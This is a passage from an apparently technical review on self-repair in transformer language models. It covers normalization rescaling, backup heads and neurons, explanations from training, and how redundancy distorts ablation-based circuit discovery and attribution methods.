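A somewhat larger change overcompensates for the lost head. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream became about 5% shorter, a ratio of about 1.053 between the old length and the new. In the same example, that ratio would add 0.79 to the correct token's logit and losing the helpful head would take away 0.53, for a net rise of 0.26. This accounts for the rises they saw after zeroing such heads.

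Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablating a head shortens the residual stream because the outputs of different components often point in similar directions. Removing a vector aligned with the rest of the stream makes the total shorter, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to be as well aligned. The shortening should be greatest where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably supporting the same token. Their top 2% sample consists of such tokens, so normalization probably plays a larger part there than on typical text.

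Whether this counts as repair depends on what the experimenter measures. Rescaling multiplies the logits of wrong tokens as well as right ones (ignoring constant terms), so it cannot change which token comes out on top. The gap between two tokens a and b grows by

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit of a − logit of b)

A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. In the "Mary and John" task, Gong and colleagues measured a gap of only 2.57, so the same ratio would add about 0.05. A study that tracks a single logit will therefore tend to find more repair by normalization than one that compares the logits of two close competitors.

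### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda looked at individual neurons in the MLP layers after the ablated head, searching for the erasure that earlier work had found in whole layers. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect.

They began with head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, whose output feeds into the last MLP layer. After resample-ablating this head, they selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron responsible for the largest repair on each token. In most cases, this neuron repaired through anti-erasure, meaning that it had been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.

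The MLP layer as a whole, however, usually raised the correct token's logit on these tokens. So a layer can raise that logit overall while individual neurons inside it lower it. The layer totals in the Chinchilla study cannot show this, because contributions of opposite sign cancel in the sum.

Rushing and Nanda reserve "erasure" for cases in which the later component is responding to the earlier one. A negative contribution alone doesn't establish this, because a component upstream of both might cause one to raise a logit and the other to lower it, without either depending on the other. Removing the one that raises the logit would then leave the negative contribution in place. The neuron's behavior after the ablation therefore helps distinguish erasure from this case.

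They then chose one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models and measured how much of that effect each neuron in the final MLP layer compensated for. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects. Splitting the contribution evenly over the layer's 11,008 neurons would give each one less than 0.01%. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, a small number of neurons also compensated for large shares.

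This sparsity is real but easy to overstate. Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons by how much they repaired, separately for each token, and such a ranking always puts some neurons at the top. Many other neurons changed in the opposite direction, so the top neurons' shares can add up to more than the head's whole contribution, with the excess canceled by neurons further down the list. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly change. The other 40% change slightly and mostly cancel out, though the total size of their changes, ignoring sign, is not negligible.

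Anti-erasure also doesn't explain how all the top neurons repair. In the three smaller models, the neurons that repaired most had typically been lowering the correct token's logit beforehand. In Llama-7B, the largest of the four models, this was true on average only of the single top neuron. The others must have repaired by adding support for the correct token, so anti-erasure explains less in that model.

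The neurons involved also change with the text. For each of the tokens where self-repair of head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was strongest, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. They connect this with suppression neurons, which other researchers had found to lower the probability of groups of related tokens. If that is right, the neurons that reduce their suppression depend on which token the head was promoting, so a fixed list of backup neurons for a head would be of little use.

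Such neurons may also be hard to label by the text that activates them. McGrath and colleagues point out that an erasing MLP responds to the prediction forming inside the model, which may have no clear counterpart in the input.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They subtracted the combined changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalization. For each token in the head's top 2%, they divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect and limited the result to between 0% and 100%. They then averaged the results.

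The result is a fraction of the head's direct effect, although the paper's discussion section describes it as a fraction of self-repair. The two fractions can differ widely. In the worked example with a logit of 15, normalization restored 58% of the direct effect but accounted for 100% of the self-repair.

Without the limits, a few extreme ratios dominated the average. But the limits also turn every negative value into zero, so two tokens with shares of −200% and 60% average 30%. Rushing and Nanda say their figure could also mean that in 30% of cases the repair by normalization is larger than the head's entire direct effect. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

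Two papers from 2026 report results that seem to make normalization much less important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* studies models that judge statements true or false. It moves one or two neurons that carry the verdict toward the values they would have for the opposite verdict, or past them, and measures how much a later neuron's contribution to the verdict changes. Using 50 pairs of statements in each of three model families, it calculates that the new normalization divisor could have caused no more than 4.5% of that change.

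The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. On true statements, this neuron contributes −2.86 to the verdict in the undamaged model, and under the strongest intervention its contribution rises by 6.94. The ratio of the divisors is 0.890. Rescaling alone would therefore change the contribution by

(0.890 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.315

which is 4.5% of 6.94. When the intervention stayed within values that the neurons naturally take, the largest share was 0.6%. In half of the tabulated cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. The neurons also went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, and multiplying by a positive number cannot reverse a sign.

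This rules out normalization as an explanation for what those neurons do, but it does not contradict the 30%, partly because the interventions differ. Deleting a head tends to shorten the residual stream, while pushing a neuron to an opposite value can lengthen it. A ratio of 0.890 means the stream grew by about 12%. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* states that its result does not carry over to deletion, where researchers still need to control for normalization.

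The two calculations also apply the rescaling to different quantities. Rushing and Nanda count its effect on the entire logit, including the contributions from every component the ablation left unchanged. With a ratio of 1.02 and a logit of 15, the effect is 0.30. The same ratio changes a single contribution of −2.86 by less than 0.06. So normalization would look minor in a neuron-by-neuron analysis even if the divisor had changed by the same amount.

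Gong and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they delete heads. Their search for backup heads in GPT-2 small ranks heads by how much more their ablation matters once the name movers are gone. The search's score is the probability that a documented backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Freezing the normalization divisors, including those inside the network, raised this score from 0.941 to 0.983.

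Blocking rescaling, one route of compensation, makes the backups easier to find. The average growth among the backups fell from 0.076 to 0.062, but among the other heads it fell further, from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had been inflating the apparent importance of heads in general.

So normalization does not create the backup signal in GPT-2 small. But the score depends only on the order of the heads, so it doesn't measure how much of the lost support for "Mary" is restored by normalization. The score could improve even if freezing the divisors eliminated a large part of the repair.

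| | Intervention | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on unrelated text | Repair by normalization, as a capped share of the head's direct effect | About 30% |
| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Move key neurons toward or past their values for the opposite verdict | Largest part of a later neuron's change that rescaling could cause | At most 4.5% |
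| Gong and colleagues | Zero the three name movers, with and without frozen divisors | How well a ranking picks out the backup heads | 0.941 unfrozen, 0.983 frozen |

Normalization's share of all self-repair varies from case to case, and none of these numbers measures it. For a last-layer head in Pythia the share is 100%, since nothing else can respond. It should be much smaller where later heads and neurons react strongly and the experimenter measures the gap between two similar logits. The 2026 results show that some components change what they contribute, beyond any rescaling. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that a single logit can recover considerably after a deletion without any such change.

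## Why training would produce redundant computation

Nobody removes attention heads from a language model in ordinary use, so a head that contributes more when another is missing protects against damage that never occurs. Its parameters could have been used to improve predictions instead. McGrath and colleagues raised this puzzle when they described the Hydra effect, and wrote that this capacity to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

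Some self-repair may occur even though training never selected for robustness. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but repair by the final normalization would happen whether or not it was useful. They warn that other cases may also be by-products of putting a network into a state that no input could produce. Heads and neurons that change their output still need an explanation, and researchers have proposed several.

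### Dropout

Dropout is not necessary for compensation, because Chinchilla 7B shows compensation and DeepMind trained it without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as a cause in GPT-2 small, and it could still strengthen compensation in the models that use it.

Some evidence supports this weaker claim. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) introduced a method that switches off whole attention heads during training. In tests on a translation model, the method made the model better able to work with heads missing. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that GPT-2 models withstand the loss of a layer better than Pythia models do, and they suspect dropout is the reason. They also point out that GPT-2 has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less.

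Dropout may discourage another form of compensation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write against part of what the previous layer wrote. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suggest that dropout in those designs may be the reason. This is plausible, because canceling another layer's output backfires if dropout has already removed some of it. But the families differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train the same model with and without dropout.

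### Breakage during training

McGrath and colleagues propose "natural dropout" as an explanation in place of dropout. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, may occasionally break a component. The network would then lose less performance if another component could do the same job. On this account, compensation would be useful only during training. They stress that this is conjecture.

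The conjecture requires components to break often enough during training to matter. If it is correct, self-repair should be strongest for the components that break most often, and weaker in models that trained more smoothly. An experimenter could look for sudden drops in a component's contribution between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and check whether backups grow afterward.

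Some evidence suggests that training disrupts working components. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the heads involved in grammatical agreement through the training of several Pythia models. In Pythia-410M, the three most important heads changed during every run. In some unusual runs, progress reversed for a while and the model had to relearn agreement. So a head can lose its role partway through training, but this doesn't show that backups softened the loss, and a gradual handover from one head to another wouldn't count as disruption.

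McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible cause. This is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to overlap. The paper does not work out how superposition would lead to compensation.

### Iterative inference

Compensation could instead follow from how layers work together in an undamaged model. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer receives a rough version of the prediction in the residual stream and reduces its error. If an ablation makes that version worse, later layers have more error to reduce. Rushing and Nanda describe how this might work for a task such as copying a name:

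1. An early component writes a signal that the task needs doing.
2. Several later heads are able to do it. The first of them to read the signal does so, and its output also marks the task as done.
3. Heads further along read that mark and contribute little.

If an experimenter ablates the first head, the mark never appears and the original signal remains, so a later head does the task. This would explain why McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output steers the backups' attention away from "Mary".

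Rushing and Nanda tested part of this idea by adding a head's own output to its input and rerunning the model. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, the head's direct effect shrank on many tokens, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. A head like this should also contribute less when an earlier head has already written something similar. But other heads contributed more after the same change, and some showed a mix of both responses.

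They also report that backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying the name, so that input is enough for them too. But this swap has the same effect as zeroing every head and MLP layer in between, so it is a more drastic version of the original knockout and adds only limited evidence.

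The order of the heads is a problem for this account. Rushing and Nanda say that the name movers are in earlier layers than the backups, but name mover 10.0 shares layer 10 with four of the eight backups, and two more backups are in layer 9. Heads 10.0 and 10.6 read the same residual stream, so the rule that the first capable head does the task can't explain why name mover 10.0 contributes strongly and backup 10.6 hardly at all.

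Rushing and Nanda give other evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be subject to self-repair, perhaps because the model needs them on every prompt. Some circuits, like the one that runs through the S-inhibition heads, also involve several steps in a fixed order, which a model could not easily repeat in layer after layer. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively.

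Even so, iterative inference can explain why copy suppression and erasure would be useful in an undamaged model, which the two dropout explanations do not. A layer that reduces error should weaken overconfident predictions as well as strengthen underconfident ones, and a smaller signal would automatically produce less suppression and erasure. McGrath and colleagues left open whether erasure has this recalibrating effect. The hypothesis fits less well with overcorrection.

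### Networks as collections of short paths

Research on image classifiers had already suggested why training might produce redundancy without dropout. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which each block adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. A signal can pass through each block or go around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half the paths. A conventional network without these bypasses has only one path, so deleting any layer disrupts it.

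They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Deleting any layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, although blocks that reduce the image's resolution mattered somewhat more. With ten blocks deleted, the error rate was still around 20%, although only about one path in a thousand remained. (The paper gives one in a million, but 2⁴⁴ divided by 2⁵⁴ is 1/1,024.) Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks into the wrong order. They trained the network without stochastic depth or any similar technique.

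Veit and colleagues then measured the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, along paths of different lengths. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, although the average path depth is about 55. This suggests that training mainly improves short paths, which have to be useful without most of the other blocks.

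Independent paths would explain why a model still works after damage, but not why it compensates, because self-repair requires at least one remaining component to change its contribution.

General robustness to disturbance doesn't seem to explain that change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured compensation in an image model by comparing the effects of ablating a block with those of disturbances of the same size and position but unrelated to what the block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

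### Removing layers and heads from transformers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the layer deletion experiment in transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely worsened the predictions. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer of their networks unusually important.

Lad and colleagues ran a larger version on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighboring layers, without retraining, and tested the models on 1 million tokens of text. They report that the altered models retained 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. These figures are for the middle of the network. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers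 in Pythia.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. This fits iterative inference, the idea that each layer makes a small improvement to a shared prediction, because the order of such layers should not matter much. Lad and colleagues suggest iterative inference best describes the later part of a model. They propose four stages: combining tokens into words and names, building up features, turning those features into predictions, and sharpening the result. They think many components contribute to the same prediction in the third stage, so losing one does little damage. They describe the evidence for the stages as tentative.

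Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of a trained model's attention heads without much effect on performance. Lad and colleagues cite later work in which about 70% of attention heads and 20% of feedforward layers could be removed with similarly little effect.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may help explain why removing individual heads does so little harm. This explanation is less convincing when most heads are removed, because many potential backups would be removed too. In that case, the task probably never needed most of the removed heads. Pruning and layer deletion measure only the total effect of a removal, so they can't distinguish a part that did nothing from one whose loss the rest of the network compensated for.

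### When redundancy appears during training

If compensation came from the transformer's design alone, it should be present from the start of training. Patrawala and colleagues tested this for the opposition between neighboring layers, using checkpoints from three models in the openly documented OLMo family. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition at 5% of training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, opposition had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern.

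The opposition strengthened even though training included weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights and would tend to remove a pattern that didn't improve the predictions. This suggests that the opposition is useful, or at least comes with something useful. Patrawala and colleagues still find it strange, since only one other layer can use a layer's output before part of it is reversed. They propose changing the architecture to reduce the opposition. If the resulting model predicted better, the opposition would seem to be a workaround for a flaw in the design.

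Training data also affects redundancy. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared a six-layer model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data. Attention patterns were more alike across layers in the Wikipedia model, whichever kind of text the researchers used to compare them. Models therefore seem to learn this repetition from natural language.

Suppression can develop quickly during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied an early period when models perform worse than chance on a task, and traced one head from the finished model back through its checkpoints. In a 160-million-parameter model, the head gave the second mention of a word less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, when performance was lowest. By step 3,000, as performance recovered, this had risen to 85%. If suppression helps correct excessive copying, it is useful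 even without ablation, and weaker suppression when an experimenter removes the copying heads would be a side effect. However, the researchers chose the head for its behavior in the finished model, so other heads might have been more important earlier.

Other studies suggest that redundancy can increase or decrease during training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, across 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run. The number stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rose to between 300 and 449. By contrast, the syntactic circuit in Pythia became sparser after the models had learned grammatical agreement. Some backups might therefore be remnants of an early, more widely spread mechanism, while others might come from heads that learn the same job late in training.

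None of these results shows when backup heads form during training. Finding out would require ablating the main heads at successive checkpoints and checking when the backup heads begin to respond.

### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models in ordinary use never lose attention heads, but they often receive text with typing errors, missing words or scanning mistakes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies how models still reach the right answer from such inputs. If the same processes also compensate for missing components, self-repair would have an everyday use.

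Two small transformers, with attention layers but no MLP layers, learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 from training data that contained no errors. At test time, between 10% and 90% of the numbers were replaced with zeros or other wrong values. The larger model, which had ten layers, got at least half of the answers right with up to 40% of the numbers corrupted. Further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted raised that limit to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences.

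Garg and Beck put clean activations back into the corrupted run, one group of positions at a time, to see where the recovery happened. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring clean positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions with damaged wording.

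Garg and Beck also disabled four, six or all eight heads in one layer of the small model by making each head spread its attention evenly. Averaged over the layers, accuracy on corrupted sequences hardly changed, so recovery does not depend on the heads of any one layer. This is the study's closest link to self-repair, which they describe as a related but distinct problem. They did not measure direct effects, so the result doesn't show whether other layers compensated or the disabled heads were unnecessary.

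Recovery also doesn't necessarily require repair. A sequence that goes up by two repeats its rule at every step, and Garg and Beck always left the last number intact, so a model can often work out the answer from the numbers that remain. They also trained both small models with a dropout rate of 0.1. The training data was clean, but dropout taught the networks to predict with some of their internal values missing, so the experiment can't show that recovery would emerge without it.

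## How redundancy misleads one-at-a-time ablation

Researchers who ablate a component assume that it helped cause the output if the output would have been different without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to David Hume and to David Lewis, who made it precise in 1973. On Lewis's definition, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Ablation tests the second condition. This test works well when an effect has one cause, but fails when a second cause can produce the same effect.

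### Overdetermination and preemption

In a standard example that Mueller borrows, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Because the bottle would still have shattered if either one of them had not thrown, the shattering depends on neither throw, which gives the absurd result that nobody broke the bottle.

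In preemption, only one of the two causes produces the effect. Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and breaks it before Billy's arrives. The outcome again doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

An experimenter can distinguish overdetermination from preemption by measuring what the other component contributes before and after the ablation. In overdetermination it contributes fully from the start, whereas in preemption it contributes little or nothing until the first component is ablated.

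Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them still has a measurable effect.

Later measurements on GPT-2 small support preemption for only some of the backup heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ablated backups with the name movers in place and again without them. Removing head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 with the name movers in place and by 0.31 without them, which fits preemption fairly well. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 had about the same effect in both conditions, so they look more like weak name movers than backups. Head 11.2 itself lowered the logit difference by 0.36 with the name movers in place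 and raised it by 0.24 without them.

Reduced erasure fits neither pattern, because a component that subtracts less after an ablation was never a second cause of the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this objection to self-repair in general, because it treats compensation as the weakening of an opposition that was there before the ablation.

If a backup compensates fully, removing the preempting cause changes nothing, so simple ablations miss both. Mueller's claim that they would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup is too optimistic in that case. In GPT-2 small, the backups for the name movers come close to compensating fully.

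### When dependence does not carry along a chain

A circuit's output may not depend on A even when the circuit diagram has arrows from A to B and from B to the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. His survival depends on ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder.

Erasure has this structure. In the toy model McGrath and colleagues used, the output depends on the later component and the later component depends on the earlier one, but removing the earlier one does not change the output.

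The computer scientist Joseph Halpern worked out when dependence does carry through. Mueller gives one set of sufficient conditions from his 2016 work:

- for every value B can take, some value of A produces it
- B lies on every causal path from A to the output

Attention heads and neurons will rarely meet the second condition, because the residual stream carries A's output past B to every later component. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer does meet it, but a unit that large is hard to interpret.

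This matters for circuits because many search methods keep only parts whose removal changes the final prediction. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, earlier researchers had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit had nothing feeding into it. Mueller searched for what changed the feature itself instead of the prediction. The new circuit had detectors for particular numbers in the first layer, lists of numbers in the second and increasing lists in the third.

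### OR gates and AND gates

Logic gates make the problem with redundancy easier to analyze. Suppose two components, A and B, feed into a later one. A component is 1 when it has its clean value and 0 when it has a corrupted one.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row, where both inputs are 1, and corrupts one of them. The OR gate still outputs 1, so corrupting A or B alone has no effect, while the AND gate falls to 0 in either case. Denoising starts in the bottom row, where both inputs are 0, and restores one of them. Restoring either input changes the OR gate's output to 1, while the AND gate stays at 0.

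Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They prove that noising finds every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, that denoising does the reverse, and that both methods find every input of an ADDER gate. The proof assumes that the gate connects directly to the output.

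They also built the gates in a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1. With x as the sum of the two outputs, the gates are:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The OR gate gives 1 both when the two heads are working (x is 2) and when one is ablated (x is 1). The ADDER gate gives 2.5 with both heads, 1.5 without the first and 1 without the second.

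### What automated searches leave out

Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising. A circuit here is a set of edges, or connections between components. Chen and colleagues compared three types of search and found that each has its own problem with OR gates.

A greedy search such as ACDC ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. When it ablates the first input of an OR gate, the output doesn't change, so it removes that input. Ablating the second input then changes the output, because the first is no longer there to compensate, so the search keeps the second. Which input survives depends only on the search order. A method such as EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all the edges at once, also tends to keep one input, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate each edge's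 effect with all the others in place, so it misses both inputs.

To see how much this matters in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds, both with noising alone and with noising and denoising combined, and counted the edges on which pairs of the resulting circuits differed. The table shows how much more the circuits differed under noising alone than under the combination, for the name task.

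| Edges in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

So a 5,000-edge EdgePruning circuit varied by about 510 more edges from run to run when the method used only noising. EAP was much more stable, but that doesn't show its circuits were complete, because a method can miss both inputs in every run.

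Chen and colleagues also use the comparison between the two directions to label edges. They treat an edge found only by noising as part of an AND gate, one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and one found by both as part of an ADDER gate. In the name task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions.

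The labels depend on how many edges each search returns. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled. The mix of gates also depends on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges. We therefore can't use these results to determine what share of the model's computation is redundant.

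### Interaction terms

Real components are rarely pure gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure how far each one departs from simple addition. For a single component, let

- noising effect = output of the clean run − output of the clean run with the component corrupted
- denoising effect = output of the corrupted run with the component restored − output of the corrupted run
- interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

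Applied to one input of each gate, the formula gives:

| Gate | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER, with inputs of 1 and 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ADDER row uses the input of 1. A negative interaction means the rest of the model reduces the component's apparent importance, and a positive one means the rest of the model adds to it.

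The largest example is name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, its denoising effect was 2.575 logits, but its noising effect was just 0.294. Because of an interaction of −2.281, noising missed almost nine-tenths of the effect the head could have by itself. The head ranked first by denoising but twelfth by noising. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, and between 15th and 128th by noising.

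Switching to denoising would correct these rankings but make others less accurate. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads carry out the first steps toward the answer, and restoring one of them has little effect while the others remain corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising ranked all nine of these heads in the top 26, while denoising ranked only head 5.5 that high, at 19th.

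They also derive a limit on how large the interaction can be:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (greatest curvature of the later computation)

Curvature here means how far the later layers' response is from a straight line. If the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same, both changes are small and so is the interaction. On a grammatical agreement task where the prompts differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996 (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). On the name task with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

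This problem is mostly absent from the standard test models for circuit discovery. These are often tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so researchers can check their results against the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs. A search method could therefore score well on these models and still miss redundant heads in a trained model.

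They recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, because its size and sign are clues to a component's role. But the sign alone isn't enough to identify a backup. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have negative interactions, although removing the name movers hardly changes their effect.

### Gradients and direct attribution

Ablating every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the planned change in an activation by the slope of the output at the activation's current value. When both inputs to an OR gate are on, the output curve is flat. In the one-layer example, x is 2 and small changes in x don't affect the output, so both heads get a score of zero.

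A third head that also outputs 1 but has no connection to the OR gate would have the same activation as either of the gate's inputs, and the same slope and ablation effect of zero. Gong and colleagues prove that no score using only these measurements from the undamaged model, however exact, can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, single ablation ranked a documented backup above another head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best gradient method reached 66.5%.

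Gradient-based estimates can also be wrong for heads that ablation identifies easily. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), activation patching ranks head 4.11, a previous token head, 7th on the name task, while attribution patching ranks it 27th and underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Correcting for curvature raises it to 12th. But the paper uses one-at-a-time activation patching as its ground truth, so a correction can match those results perfectly and still miss every component that one-at-a-time patching misses.

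*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a larger mismatch. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads, to reverse or sort short lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye then ranked the 20 heads and MLP layers in two ways: by the size of the gradient on their weights, and by how much accuracy fell after ablating each one. The rankings correlated at 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting. In one of the ten sorting runs, the correlation was −0.18.

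Ye calls components with large gradients and small ablation effects "Gradient Bloats", and those with small gradients and large effects "Hidden Heroes". On sorting, removing a single Bloat reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, which the paper describes as 14 times the drop predicted from the individual results.

The factor of 14 is the joint loss divided by the average loss from removing one component, not by the sum of those losses. Ye counted 35 Bloats among the attention heads over ten runs, or about 3.5 per run. At 3.1 points each, their losses would sum to about 11 points, so the joint loss is about four times the sum. This estimate is rough because the count leaves out MLP layers, but the effect is still large. The effect also varied a lot between runs. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and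 the joint loss was 14 points. In another, removing single Bloats slightly improved accuracy, but removing all of them reduced it from 73% to zero.

That last run comes close to overdetermination, but it could equally be preemption, because Ye didn't measure whether the remaining components changed what they contributed.

The results also undercut the paper's claim that gradients overvalue the Bloats. Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance. But when Ye removed the top two components of each type together from the sorting models, removing the Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points and removing the Hidden Heroes lowered it by 13.9. At least on sorting, the Bloats' large gradients reflected their importance as a group, which single ablation had missed.

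Direct logit attribution avoids this mistake because it measures what each component writes toward the answer, even if other components write the same thing. It still misses components that have no direct effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that any circuit built from its own ranking also omits these components, because researchers never consider them as candidates.

### How the choice of ablation changes the result

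*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Researchers must choose what to replace a component's output with, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, whether to do so at every word, and whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one.

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

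- Ablating edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores.
- Replacing outputs with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every word gave lower scores than ablating at the words the circuit specifies.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and word positions, and the test that best matched this description gave a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the full model's does, which can happen when an ablation also removes components that push the output away from that name.

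The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Even within the middle half of the prompts, scores could differ by up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues traced a disagreement between ablation methods to its source in a compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of the model's edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. The edge seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves that information, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms that used resampling against a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and all three appeared to fail. When the reference circuit was also based on resampling, all three recovered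 it perfectly.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task, so neither answer is simply wrong. Zero ablation of the name circuit tests how the model comes to predict a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that in place and tests how it selects the right one.

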